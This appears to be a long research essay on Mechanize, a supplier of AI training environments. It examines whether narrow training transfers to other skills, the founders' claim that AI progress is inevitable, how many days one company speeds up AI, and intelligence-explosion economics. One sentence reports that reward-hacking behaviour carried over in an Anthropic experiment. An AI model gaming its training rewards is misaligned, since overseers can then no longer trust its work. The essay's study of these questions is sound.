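In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Maggie Huan and colleagues tested more than 20 openly available models tuned for reasoning. Most of those that had improved at mathematics did not improve much elsewhere. The researchers then trained copies of one model on mathematics alone, using different methods. Reinforcement learning produced gains that carried over to other subjects, while teaching the model to imitate written solutions often made it worse at those subjects. If this holds for office tasks, a training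 environment's effect on a model's general ability depends on how the lab uses the environment, which the supplier often doesn't know.

Zhoujun Cheng and colleagues studied reinforcement learning across six fields of reasoning. Models improved at mathematics, programming and science even when trained on problems from other fields, but they improved at logic puzzles, simulation and questions about tables mainly when they practised those tasks directly. The researchers linked the difference to how much of each subject the model had already seen in its initial broad training. Much office work depends on private records and unwritten habits that are rare on the internet, so on this evidence models may need to practise it directly. This suggests that each training environment teaches a fairly narrow skill, which is good for companies that supply environments.

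Researchers also disagree about whether reinforcement learning creates new abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable. Yang Yue and colleagues found that, given many attempts at each problem, models solved more problems before reinforcement learning than after it. Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a model for longer and on more varied tasks, and it found solutions that the original model never reached. The second result fits the Mechanize founders' forecast better, but it comes from a small model working on puzzles, mathematics and code, not simulated jobs.

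Bad behaviour can also carry over, as it did in Anthropic's reward-hacking experiment, so a lab that trains a model on a narrow set of tasks can't assume that the training will affect only those tasks.

None of these studies tested whether a month of simulated accounting makes a leading model better at, say, running a laboratory, which is the question that matters most. But a model can become general even if its skills don't transfer. An AI lab that buys environments for a thousand kinds of work and trains one model on all of them ends up with a model that can do all thousand. Transfer would make this cheaper and faster, but the critics' concern about generality doesn't depend on it.

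Labs are more likely to combine skills in this way if specialised models can't compete with general ones. In mathematics, specialised models lost ground quickly. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, built for mathematics, reached silver-medal standard on the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, but people first had to translate the problems into a formal language, and the systems took up to three days on some of them. A year later, a version of Google's general-purpose Gemini reached gold-medal standard working in ordinary language within the competition's time limit. In programming, OpenAI's general model o3 did better on the 2024 informatics olympiad than an earlier model that used strategies engineers had designed for the contest.

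Specialist models do better in some kinds of real work than in contests. In February 2025 the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began to run an AI model trained on weather data alongside its conventional forecasts, and no chatbot could have taken its place. In October 2025 Cursor, which makes coding tools, released Composer, a model it had trained for software engineering. Cursor said Composer was about four times as fast as models of similar ability but not as good as the best general ones. Specialist models seem to keep their advantage where the data are unlike ordinary text, or where speed and price matter more than quality. But most office work consists of language, documents and computer programs, where general models are strongest.

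### A test for narrowness

The arguments suggest four conditions for calling a labour-replacing system narrow:

1. **Bounded domain.** The developer can say in advance what kinds of task the system does, and it performs badly at others. Instructions to stay on topic aren't enough.
2. **Bounded actions.** Something outside the model limits what it can do, such as a payment system that rejects large transfers.
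3. **Separate weights.** The model that does the job isn't also available for unrelated jobs.
4. **No transfer back.** The developer doesn't use the work, or data from it, to train a general model.

The first two conditions concern the product, and the last two its effect on the rest of AI. A small model that copies one skill from a large one can still meet the fourth condition, because the skill moves only from the general model to the narrow one.

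| System | Bounded domain | Bounded actions | Separate weights | No transfer back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein-structure predictor | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly |
| Self-driving taxi | Yes | Yes | Depends on design | Depends on owner |
| Customer-service agent on a general model | No | Yes, if the employer sets limits | No | Depends on contract |
| General office worker | No | No | No | No |

AlphaFold comes closest to meeting every condition. It takes in a description of molecules and returns their likely shape, and a scientist decides what to do next. It doesn't fully meet the last condition, because other developers can learn from its published methods and predictions, but knowledge of protein shapes is of very little use in building a chatbot that can manage an office. A system like this can save a great deal of skilled labour.

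A machine can replace a worker and have a lot of autonomy without being general. A self-driving taxi, for example, acts without a driver and can kill people, but it can only drive. It is harder to judge whether the weights of the model that drives it are narrow. In 2024, researchers at the taxi company Waymo described EMMA, an experimental driving model built on the general-purpose model Gemini. A taxi that ran on such a model would use weights derived from a general-purpose system, and if its owner then used the driving data to improve Gemini, the effects of the work would no longer be narrow.

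The customer-service agent is less specialised than it looks. A shop might protect itself by allowing the agent only to look up orders and pay refunds of up to $50. The underlying model can still write software and give legal advice, and the lab sells it to other customers who set different limits. Like an invoice company that rents a model, the shop adds to general capabilities only if its contract lets the lab train on its data.

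An AI built to do general office work fails every condition, because meeting any of them would make it less useful. An employer wants it to handle whatever comes up, use any program on the computer and learn next year's job as well as this year's. The employer could limit its permissions, but each limit would leave some work for a person to do. Mechanize's announcement described this system, which is strong in all three of Aguirre's properties.

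The environments that Mechanize sells are much more limited than that, but they still don't meet the last condition, because labs buy them to improve a general model. The same bookkeeping environment would meet the condition if the buyer used it to train a small, separate bookkeeping model and kept the results in that model. A company that served such buyers would provide the kind of push towards specialised AI that Ó hÉigeartaigh hoped for.

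## How much one company changes the pace of AI

Mechanize's counterfactual effect is how much sooner the labs' general models gain a skill because of its environments. Suppose the company sells a lab an environment for training a model to repair large programs. If a rival would have sold the lab an equally good one a month later, Mechanize has brought that skill forward by a month. If the lab's own engineers had already half finished a similar environment, Mechanize may have brought it forward by only a few days.

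Neither a company's size nor its ambition shows how much it changes the pace of AI. Mechanize's investors bought a share of its future profits, but a firm can make large profits from work that a competitor would have done a week later. Google, by contrast, published the design of the transformer in 2017 for anyone to use, and nearly all of today's language models rely on it. A plan to automate the economy shows what the founders want, but not how soon others would do it without them.

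### The case for a fixed future

In October 2025, Mechanize's founders argued in *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) that nobody can change where AI is going, because physical limits and economic incentives largely settle which technologies people develop and in what order. They compared humanity to a stream that eventually reaches the valley floor whatever barriers people put in its way. On this view, a company can speed up the replacement of workers or leave that to somebody else, but it can't choose whether AI replaces workers or helps them.

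The founders' first evidence is that inventors often make the same discovery at about the same time. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to smelt aluminium. Hans von Ohain in Germany and Frank Whittle in Britain first ran their jet engines about a month apart in 1937. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. The founders see the same pattern in AI. They estimate that enough computing power to train GPT-4 became available around 2020, two years before OpenAI trained the model.

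These cases are good evidence that inventors are replaceable. If Bell had never been born, people would probably have had telephones at about the same time. But the founders picked inventions that somebody did make, so their list can't show how often possible inventions are never made. The GPT-4 example also shows how vague the word "soon" is. A two-year gap hardly matters in the history of aluminium, but it matters a great deal to someone who expects superintelligence within five years.

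The founders also cite societies that were isolated from each other. When the Spanish reached Mexico in 1519, they and the Aztecs had developed separately for more than 10,000 years, yet both had irrigated farms, cities laid out in grids, currency, bureaucracies and standing armies. The founders conclude that a problem often has only one efficient solution, which every society finds.

In *Technocalvinism*, Luke Drago replied that the Aztecs knew about the wheel and put it on children's toys, but never used it for transport. Some historians explain this by the lack of suitable draught animals. Drago isn't convinced, because people can push carts and the Aztecs already made slaves carry their goods. He also points out that the ancient Greeks built a mechanical computer to track the heavens, and that nobody made anything as complex again until at least the fourteenth century. His title refers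 to John Calvin's doctrine that God has decided in advance who will be saved, because he thinks the founders use claims of inevitability to escape blame. He has a commercial stake in the dispute too, because he co-founded Workshop Labs, which is developing AI models that serve individual people and help them compete.

Drago's examples refute the strict claim that every society makes the same inventions in the same order. They are weaker evidence against the looser claim that a useful enough technology arrives eventually, since wheels are common in Mexico today. Drago calls this version unfalsifiable because its defenders can always say that more time is needed. He is right that it predicts no dates, so it can't be used to estimate how much a company has changed the pace.

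Starting work on a technology early can also fail to make it arrive sooner. In 1620, Cornelis Drebbel built the first submarine that could be steered, but navies didn't use submarines in combat for almost two centuries because nobody could yet propel them adequately or keep a crew breathing for long. Mechanize could be in a similar position. If today's models lack something that practice can't teach them, more training environments will do little to speed up full automation.

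### Bans, substitutes and delay

The founders expected readers to object that governments have often restricted technology. They answer that restrictions fail when a technology gives its users a quick and overwhelming advantage. Catholic monarchs censored the printing press without stopping Protestantism. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s the United States treated strong encryption as a munition, but the software spread over the internet and the policy collapsed within five years.

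Silk is a case on the other side. China kept the method of making it from spreading west for centuries after the Silk Road opened, although foreigners wanted it. This is weak evidence about AI, because secrets spread faster now and silk gave no military advantage. But it shows that even a strong economic incentive doesn't determine when a technology will spread.

Nuclear weapons are the founders' main example, because no other weapon can do the same job and several countries built them despite international efforts to prevent it. But although governments failed to prevent the weapons, they have had a good deal of influence over their spread, number and use. Nine countries have nuclear weapons, while others that could build them, such as Japan and Germany, have not. The world's stockpile is much smaller than it was in the 1980s, and no country has used one in war since 1945.

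Human cloning looks like a technology that people have declined to use. The founders reply that it has been feasible for only about one generation, and that a country would have to wait decades for any advantage from it. That wait is a fair reason to think AI would be harder to give up, since a company can profit from a better model within weeks. But the founders treat a delay of one generation as too short to matter, when it would be an enormous gain for someone who fears that superintelligence will arrive before people know how to control it.

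The founders argue that nuclear power was easy to restrict because coal, gas and dams could produce electricity at a similar price. Drago agrees that substitutes matter but is more hopeful. Fossil fuels had no good substitute for a long time, so governments subsidised renewable energy until it could compete on price. He thinks people could do the same for AI by developing a substitute for full automation.

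The founders don't believe such a substitute can last. A cleaner with a better vacuum can still clean only one room at a time, while a company with a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms without any staff. For the same reason, they expect machines that do the whole job to outcompete tools in nearly every occupation. Drago answers that people who fear losing their jobs will pay for tools that keep them employable, and that having so many customers would help those tools improve quickly. He acknowledges that the tools have to arrive before too many people lose their wages and can no longer buy them.

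The founders have the better argument about what companies will eventually buy, as Gwern did when he predicted that agents would displace tools. But their argument applies only once the robots work and cost less than the cleaner. Drago's plan depends on what happens before then, and he admits that he can't guarantee it will succeed.

### Arrival and date

The founders concede that people may be able to delay a transformative technology or regulate its use. They deny only that humanity could do without it altogether. Their claim that full automation is "inevitable" therefore leaves its date open. Their essay ends by inviting software engineers to help "accelerate the inevitable", which makes sense only if the date can change.

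Drago thinks the invitation undermines the founders' claim of inevitability. Marx called revolution a law of history and then wrote a pamphlet to bring it about, and Drago suspects that the founders, like Marx, don't fully believe their own claim. But the founders can consistently help along something they think is inevitable, because their help could make it happen sooner. If they make this reply, though, they can't also claim that their company changes nothing.

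*Water Above the Ocean*, an essay by a self-described technological determinist, accepts much of the founders' picture of history but rejects their conclusion. The writer believes the British Empire was bound to lose its colonies. Canada and Australia gained independence gradually, while India's independence displaced millions of people and left hundreds of thousands dead. The writer fears that faster AI would give society less time to plan for a change that is coming anyway. The example only partly supports this fear, since America broke away quickly, through a war, and became the most powerful country in the world. But it does show that the same outcome can involve very different numbers of deaths, a point that a commenter on the forum LessWrong illustrated by comparing a car that stops by braking with one that stops by hitting a wall.

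Kulveit objected to the stream comparison. He wrote that humanity coordinates badly now, but that he sees a trend towards more deliberate choice, and that a civilisation able to act deliberately could choose among technologies. One reader replied that such a change might take a hundred years or more, while the problem is ten to fifty years away. This is a serious objection to waiting for a wiser civilisation. It has less force against agreements on a single technology, which governments have sometimes reached in a few years, as with nuclear tests and ozone-damaging chemicals.

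The founders are probably right that many groups would pursue automation even if Mechanize had never existed, but history can't settle how much a particular firm changes the timing. Drago believes that Google's publication of the transformer, the donations that started OpenAI, and the release of ChatGPT have already brought advanced AI decades closer. He doesn't estimate what would have happened without them, and somebody else might have made each move a year or two later. The organisations he names had also done something new, whereas several other firms sell the same kind of product as Mechanize.

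### Whether one startup is too small to matter

On the Effective Altruism Forum, a site where people discuss how to do the most good, one commenter found it strange that anyone expected Mechanize to speed up AI by more than a negligible amount. The commenter wrote that people start AI companies with enormous ambitions all the time and that the companies usually fall short. Much larger firms, including Tesla and Alphabet, were already trying to automate labour.

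This was a sensible forecast for a startup that had just opened, but the prediction of failure has held up less well than the rest. Large labs train on environments like those Mechanize makes, and Google wanted Mechanize's engineers. But a successful company can still have a negligible effect on the pace of AI if others would have done the same work.

One early investor in Mechanize has said that the founders had no trouble raising money and that his investment partly took the place of another investor's. His decision therefore had much less effect on the company than the amount he invested would suggest. The same reasoning applies to customers, who can buy from a rival, and to staff, who might have joined one. Even a company worth half a billion dollars can have almost no effect if many others would take its place. By contrast, one person can have a vast effect when nobody else would do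 the same thing, as when the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged in 1983 that a warning of five incoming American missiles was a false alarm.

Barnett defends Mechanize by arguing that accelerating AI is likely to be good for the world, not that the company is too small to matter. He made this argument on the forum after Chris Leong criticised the company for starting with software engineering. Leong asked why the founders, if they feared that progress might stall, didn't at least wait until it had. That is hard to answer for anyone who wants only to prevent stagnation, but Barnett wanted to accelerate AI so that people alive today would have the benefits sooner.

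Work on capabilities might even slow AI down. In comments on *A BOTEC estimating the effects of an AI capabilities project*, a back-of-the-envelope calculation about one engineer's coding project, a reader suggested that the average project distracts people from advancing the most capable models. An engineer with a side project might otherwise have joined a leading lab. The same reader noted that such projects could also draw more people into AI, some of whom would join those labs. The distraction argument fits Mechanize poorly because its customers are the leading labs, but the company's effect still depends on what each employee would have done otherwise. The three founders had been measuring AI at a nonprofit, so their move probably added to capabilities work. An engineer who left a rival environment company added much less.

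Other people on the forum thought that the founders' intentions mattered even if they were unlikely to succeed. That is a reasonable way to judge the founders, but intentions alone don't change how soon AI is developed. One of them also suspected that critics were reacting as though Mechanize had already had a huge effect.

Mechanize could affect the pace of AI beyond its own sales if its success persuades others to found similar companies. Jeroen W, writing the day after the launch, feared another Anthropic, meaning a company whose founders had links to people worried about AI risk and which ended up advancing capabilities. Drago regards the October essay as a way to recruit scarce engineers by telling them that the outcome is certain. Leong worries that forecasting organisations will stop hiring people with varied views if employees may leave to profit from what they learned. All of these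 effects are plausible, but nobody has measured them. It's also unclear how many of the newer environment companies were imitating Mechanize and how many were attracted by the labs' spending.

### An illustrative estimate

A rough calculation shows how much these disagreements matter. It multiplies the years a company has operated by its share of the environments that labs use, the share of AI progress due to environments, and the fraction of its work that rivals would not have replaced. The figures below are illustrative and don't come from measurements of Mechanize.

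| Input | Low case | High case | Can anyone check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of operation | 1 | 1 | Yes, from public records |
| Company's share of environments | 2% | 10% | Yes, with sales figures from labs and suppliers |
| Share of progress due to environments | 20% | 50% | Only partly, so a guess |
| Fraction not replaced by rivals | 30% | 80% | No, so a guess |
| **AI progress brought forward** | **0.0012 years (0.4 days)** | **0.04 years (15 days)** | |

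In the low case, environments account for a fifth of a year's progress, or 73 days. The company made 2 per cent of them, which is worth about a day and a half. Rivals would have supplied 70 per cent of that anyway, so the company sped up progress by about ten hours. In the high case, environments account for about 183 days of progress, and the company contributed 18 of those days. Rivals would have supplied only a fifth of that contribution, so the company sped up progress by about two weeks.

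Mechanize had been operating for about a year and a half by October 2026. With the same percentages, its total would be between 0.7 and 22 days.

The company's share of environments is the easiest of the uncertain inputs to narrow down. Mechanize's staff might make roughly 1,700 tasks in a year. At $20,000 each, a top price that labs rarely pay, those tasks would bring in $34 million, or 3.4 per cent of the market if labs spend $1 billion a year on environments. Selling the same task to several labs would raise the share, and a larger market would lower it. A share of 10 per cent therefore looks high, unless Mechanize's tasks improve models much more per dollar than other companies' tasks do.

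The contribution of environments to progress is much harder to estimate. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) studied the "time horizon" published by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete about half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Both the time horizon and the computing power used for AI grew exponentially at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. In the researchers' model, spending on computing also leads to better algorithms, and from this they derive that the time horizon must grow in proportion to computing power. If that is right, 20 per cent may overstate the contribution of environments. But it is hard to separate the effects of causes that grew together, and the model has no separate term for environments. A lab could learn more by training two copies of a model, one with a supplier's tasks and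 one without, though it would have little reason to publish the result.

Whether rivals would have filled the gap depends on how quickly they can expand. The Information, citing a person with knowledge of Fleet's finances, reported that the company's annualised revenue grew from $1 million late one year to more than $60 million the next. Scale AI advertises that it can deliver ready-made environments within weeks. Both suggest that a lab could quickly replace an ordinary task. Good graders are harder to replace, because people who can build them are scarce. That scarcity makes it harder for rivals to expand, but it also means that Mechanize's engineers would have been in demand elsewhere, perhaps at those same rivals.

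People often leave out the last input, which amounts to assuming that nobody would have replaced any of the work. This mistake raises the low case from 0.4 days to 1.5. It is also a mistake to assume that rivals would have replaced everything at once, which makes the estimated effect zero whatever the company does. Replacement usually takes time, and that delay is part of the effect.

The calculation also assumes that every environment contributes equally, though a lab that lost 2 per cent of them would presumably drop the least useful ones first. But if Mechanize's tasks are among the best, its share of the tasks understates its effect. The two results aren't firm limits, because they leave out imitation and recruitment and because an input could lie outside its range. They also describe AI progress in general, not when AI will gain any particular skill. Estimating how much risk a few days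 add requires a separate calculation.

The engineers who moved to Google no longer sell environments, so their effect on the pace of AI needs a separate estimate. If they help Google catch up with other labs in coding, the most capable models may not improve any sooner, at least at first. But Google's rivals could respond by moving faster, which would spread the effect beyond Google.

The estimate is also for one company, and multiplying it by the number of companies would understate the effect of the whole industry. Suppose fifty suppliers each make 2 per cent of the environments, and each brings progress forward by about 0.44 days a year. These add up to about 22 days. But if all fifty stopped, and labs didn't build the environments themselves, there would be no rivals to take over and the loss would be the full 73 days. An engineer deciding whether to join Mechanize can reasonably count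 on others to do much of the work anyway, but a government deciding whether to restrict the whole industry can't.

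## Whether automating ordinary jobs speeds up AI research

The estimate of how many days Mechanize has gained treats AI progress as a single quantity that each environment increases a little. An environment would matter more if it taught a skill that helped AI systems do AI research, because faster research would help them gain every other skill sooner too. Mechanize's founders doubt that this effect is large. They expect AI to change the world mainly by doing ordinary jobs, and to take over research only after it has taken over much of the other work people do.

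### The case for ordinary jobs

Erdil and Barnett made the economic argument shortly before they launched the company, in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. They were answering the heads of AI labs, such as Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who expect most of AI's benefits to come through scientific research. American output per hour of work grew by about 1.9 per cent a year between 1988 and 2022. Erdil and Barnett attribute about 0.2 percentage points of that to private research and development (R&D) and another 0.2 to public R&D, which together make up roughly a fifth of the growth. About half came from giving workers more equipment and buildings, and much of the rest from sources such as better management and practice on the job. The United States also spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research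 labour, so they argue that a company that wants to create the most value should automate labour in general.

Erdil and Barnett also argued that research takes much more than reasoning. They reviewed 14 tasks that medical scientists do and judged that only six, such as writing articles and grant applications, need abstract reasoning alone. Only one of those six is among the five most important tasks. The tasks that need more include handling toxic materials, preparing tissue samples and directing studies. An AI system able to do all that could also do most other jobs, so they expected several waves of ordinary automation before AI fully took over research.

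Marcus Abramovitch, who disclosed that he had invested in Mechanize, makes a safety version of this argument. He worries far less about economically useful AI than about the "geniuses in a data center" that he thinks Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman are pursuing. His investment is a reason to check the argument carefully. It holds only if AI workers and AI geniuses are different products that come from different training.

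*GATE* (2025), an economic model from Epoch AI, shows how broad automation could speed up growth. In the model, investors spend money on chips and on hardware and software research, which produce "effective compute", or computing power adjusted for better algorithms. With more effective compute, AI can do a larger share of the economy's tasks and supply more digital workers for each one. Output rises, and the economy reinvests part of it in AI.

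So even in a model that fits the founders' thesis, automating ordinary jobs speeds up AI, because it pays for more research and more chips. We can't use the model to estimate how much Mechanize contributes to this, because it leaves out the availability and quality of training data, which Mechanize sells. It also assumes that a single benevolent planner makes all the investments to maximise consumption, which rules out a race between labs. And it suits the years before full automation better than the years after, since, for example, the computing power devoted to training falls to zero once AI can do every task in the model.

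### AI research is also a job

The share of AI's value that comes from research is a poor measure of how much research affects the pace of AI progress. Even if AI research brought in only one dollar of every hundred that AI earns, it could still determine how soon AI earns the other 99.

Medical science is also a poor guide to AI research, the kind of research that matters here. An AI researcher reads papers, writes programs, runs experiments on remote computers and decides what to try next. Software engineering is a large part of the job, and none of it involves tissue samples or toxic materials. The founders' first product, environments for software engineering, improves the skill that AI labs use most in their own work, even if the founders aim to automate the jobs of accountants and travel agents.

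Erdil and Barnett wrote that an automated researcher would have to operate ordinary computer programs, coordinate with human colleagues and finish complex projects over long periods. Mechanize, the company they helped found, promised at its launch to build environments that would teach nearly the same skills. If they are right about what AI systems lack as researchers, Mechanize is working to supply it. Aguirre probably had something like this in mind when he called the automation of labour and runaway intelligence "inextricably linked", although his short post doesn't explain the link.

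In the podcast interview that thezvi reviewed, Erdil and Besiroglu replied that AI research matters less than people think, because most progress has come from using more computing power. They also said that AI could solve a new mathematical problem but was much worse at choosing which problem to work on. thezvi objected that they seemed to treat anything short of complete automation as unimportant. Under the limit that Gwern described for human overseers, AI that instantly did 90 per cent of a researcher's work could make research up to ten times as fast, and AI that did 98 per cent could make it up to fifty times as fast. A lab could therefore gain a lot from AI that never chooses a research question, if people are the main cause of delay.

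### When research feeds on itself

An intelligence explosion is rapid, self-reinforcing AI progress driven by AI systems that do AI research. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine more intelligent than any person could design better machines, and that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) explains that an explosion might not follow, because even a fully automated laboratory could slow down if each discovery makes the next one harder.

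A standard equation from the economics of innovation separates the two effects:

growth rate of A = c × R^λ × A^(−β)

*A* is the level of the software, measured by how little computing power a developer needs to reach a given ability, so doubling *A* halves the computing power needed. Cunningham and colleagues give the example that matching the basic performance of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, took about 700 times less computing power by 2026. *R* is research effort, and *c* is a constant that sets the starting speed.

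The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much extra research effort helps. If λ is 0.8, doubling the number of researchers multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.8, or about 1.74, rather than by 2, because some researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly good ideas become harder to find. If β is 0.5, the same researchers make progress about 71% as fast after *A* has doubled.

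Now suppose AI does all the research. When the software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers, so *R* rises in proportion to *A*. The growth rate of *A* is then proportional to A^(λ−β), so it rises as the software improves if λ is greater than β and falls if λ is smaller. If they are equal, the software's efficiency keeps doubling at regular intervals.

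The following figures assume that λ is 0.8 and that the first doubling takes a year.

| Doubling of the software | Time it takes if β is 0.5 | Time it takes if β is 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 9.7 months | 15.8 months |
| Fifth | 5.2 months | 3 years |
| Tenth | 1.8 months | 12 years |

When β is 0.5, each doubling takes about 19 per cent less time than the one before, and any number of doublings would fit into about five years and four months. Nothing real can improve without limit, so the equation must fail at some point. How far the software improves before then matters most to anyone worried about the outcome. When β is 1.2, progress slows down even though AI has replaced every researcher.

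### Experiments need chips

The equation leaves out the large amount of computing power that AI researchers need to test new ideas. According to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, about 90 per cent of the computing that OpenAI used for R&D in 2024 went on experiments, and only about 10 per cent went on final training runs. If a lab had ten times as many researchers but no more chips, most of them would spend their time waiting to run experiments.

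Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which describes how easily one input can replace another. Erdil and Barnett borrow a figure of 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing. Suppose the same figure holds for AI research, and that researchers and computing power matter equally at the start. With a fixed stock of chips, ten times as many researchers would then produce 2.4 times the effective research effort, and a hundred times as many would produce 3.7 times. No number of additional researchers could raise it beyond about five times its starting level. At an elasticity of 1 or more, there is no such limit.

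Nobody knows whether a figure from factories applies to AI labs. Erdil and Barnett offer it as a reason for caution, and they note that computing power for experiments and software efficiency have both grown by a factor of three or four a year, which suggests that the two are connected. They had earlier thought a software-only explosion about as likely as not, assuming that software progress depended only on researchers' effort. Once they took the need for experiments into account, they called it unlikely, though they admitted that the evidence was poor.

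Progress could also stop because AI improves only part of the work. Suppose training a model takes two steps of 50 days of computing each, and AI research makes the second step ten times as efficient. The total falls from 100 days to 55. Further research on the second step can never bring the total below 50, so the rapid progress ends unless AI also learns to improve the first step. Cunningham and colleagues expect such "growth spurts" because AI is likely to be better at some parts of research than at others. *Lossy self-improvement*, from the AI newsletter Interconnects, argues more generally that friction will slow progress. It predicts that adding more agents and computing to a problem will bring more waste and repetition, and that in hindsight progress will look closer to linear than exponential.

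### How close the estimates come

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, writing for the research group Forethought in 2025, argued that feedback from automated research could be strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. According to the historical studies that Cunningham and colleagues review, including Eth and Davidson's, software progress slows down unless research effort increases. An explosion in software progress would therefore depend on AI supplying the additional effort.

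In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data on staff and computing at leading labs to study the computing bottleneck. Researchers could largely make up for a shortage of chips in one version of their analysis, but hardly at all in another, which assumed that useful experiments must grow along with the largest models. Both later worked on the Cunningham paper, which calls the results inconclusive.

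That paper gives the most complete estimate. It starts from the ratio of λ to β, which must exceed 1 for an explosion when AI does all the research. If software has improved at a steady rate, extra effort must have just offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas, so the ratio equals the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research effort. The researchers assume that software and research effort have each roughly tripled every year, which puts the ratio at 1, the threshold for an explosion.

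People still do much of the research, however, so the researchers also have to estimate how much research effort grows as AI improves. They measure AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests. Doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score. For the process to sustain itself without more people or chips, those 4.5 points would have to double research effort, so each point would have to raise it by roughly 15 per cent.

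Between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8 in 2026, Anthropic's models gained 16 points. Anthropic staff estimated in 2026 that Claude made them about four times as productive. If AI gave them no benefit at the start of that period, as the researchers assume, their productivity rose by about 9 per cent for each point. On this estimate, doubling software efficiency raises research effort by slightly less than 50 per cent, which isn't enough for a self-sustaining acceleration.

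The true average is probably lower. The researchers think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and faster work by staff doesn't speed up research in proportion, because research also depends on computing. But later points could still have added more than earlier ones. Suppose the first eight points had made staff 1.4 times as productive and the next eight had brought the total to four times. Each of the later points would then have added about 14 per cent, which is close to the threshold.

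The threshold depends on how fast software has been improving, and published estimates of that rate differ widely. If efficiency grew by a factor of 2.5 a year, the required gain would be about 18 per cent per point. If it grew tenfold, as one 2026 estimate suggests, the required gain would fall to about 7 per cent, and even the 9 per cent would be high enough. In a METR note (2026), two of the paper's authors called their calibration "very loose" and said they couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The calculation is more useful for identifying which measurements the labs should publish than as evidence that an explosion is far off.

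These estimates also hold computing power fixed, leaving out the money AI would earn. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds a feedback loop in which higher output pays for more research. In its simple simulation, growth becomes infinite within six years if AI does all software research and 5 per cent of the work in other sectors. The simulation assumes that AI has already taken over software research, which is the step in dispute. But it suggests that the founders' "general automation explosion" and the intelligence explosion their critics fear could reinforce each other. A lab that earns more from automated bookkeeping can buy more chips, which relieves the bottleneck that Erdil and Barnett's argument relies on.

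An explosion would not necessarily multiply the few days that Mechanize may have gained. Suppose an environment puts AI software one day ahead of where it would have been. If progress after that depends only on how good the software already is, every later stage also arrives one day sooner, whether progress is speeding up or slowing down. The effect would be larger if the environment changed the research process itself, for instance by teaching models to run long projects that had needed a person. The skills a supplier chooses to teach could therefore matter more than the number of tasks it sells.

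### The founders' dates and the record since

When Mechanize launched, Erdil and Besiroglu didn't expect AI to be able to do everything a remote employee does until about 2040 to 2045, thezvi reports. *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, the podcast episode in which they said so, describes them as rejecting the idea of an intelligence explosion but expecting an economy that doubles every year or two. In an earlier debate with Erdil, Barnett expected AI to transform the economy within 10 to 15 years, while Erdil thought it would take more than 30.

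One of the founders' reasons for expecting a slowdown was that computing power could grow only about a thousandfold more before it became too expensive. Cunningham and colleagues cite growth in training computing of four to five times a year since 2010. At that rate, it would grow a thousandfold in four or five years, so the slowdown would begin around 2030. thezvi replied that algorithms were also improving and that AI was already speeding up the work. Both could be right, since better algorithms would soften a slowdown caused by limited computing power without necessarily preventing it.

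The founders expected AI to disrupt ordinary work before it took over research. That order is easier to check than a forecast for the 2040s, which can't be proven wrong in 2026. Most of the evidence comes from the labs themselves, and Cunningham and colleagues collect much of it.

| Measure | Result | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity of Anthropic staff who use Claude, 2026 | About 4 times | Staff, in the company's own survey |
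| Code that each Anthropic engineer adds per day, 2024 to mid-2026 | About 8 times | The company |
| Research decisions on which Claude did better than human researchers, April 2026 | 64%, up from 50% for 2025 models | The company |
| Share of OpenAI's research computing that goes to AI coding inside the company, first half of 2026 | Grew 100-fold | The company |
| Productivity of technical workers who use AI, early 2026 | 1.4 to 2 times | Workers, in a survey by METR |
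| Effect of AI on firms' productivity or employment over three years | None, according to 9 in 10 executives | Over 5,000 executives, in a survey by economists |

The company figures have obvious weaknesses. Writing more code doesn't necessarily lead to more discoveries, and a lab that is raising money benefits when its research looks fast. Workers' own estimates can also be wrong, even when they have no reason to exaggerate. In a 2025 experiment at METR, experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer to finish tasks when they could use AI, but believed that it had made them faster. The experiment tested the tools of early 2025, so it is weak evidence about later ones, but it shows why the fourfold figure needs checking.

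OpenAI's figure is harder to dismiss because computing power is scarce, and what the company uses to run coding agents can't also train a model or serve customers. A hundredfold rise in six months suggests that OpenAI found the agents valuable, although the share may have been tiny at the start. The rise also weakens Erdil and Barnett's argument that companies have little incentive to automate R&D because so much of the benefit goes to others, since an AI lab can use its own discoveries straight away.

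AI looks less impressive in tests of whole research projects than in the productivity figures. Dhruv Trehan and Paras Chopra (2026) had AI systems attempt four research projects on their own, and found weaknesses in judging what was worth pursuing and in carrying it out. In the labs' own tests, their 2026 models generally beat people who had 8 to 40 hours to optimise a program, but often failed at complicated debugging. AI has done best on tasks where a computer can score the result, and training environments are also easiest to build for those tasks.

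So far the order looks different from the one the founders expected. AI seems to have changed work inside the leading labs more than in most other firms, where nine in ten executives had noticed no effect. The founders could answer that they were predicting when AI would take over research entirely, which it hadn't done when these measurements were made. That is a fair defense of their forecast, but it gives little reassurance about the risk, because AI can speed up AI research long before taking it over.

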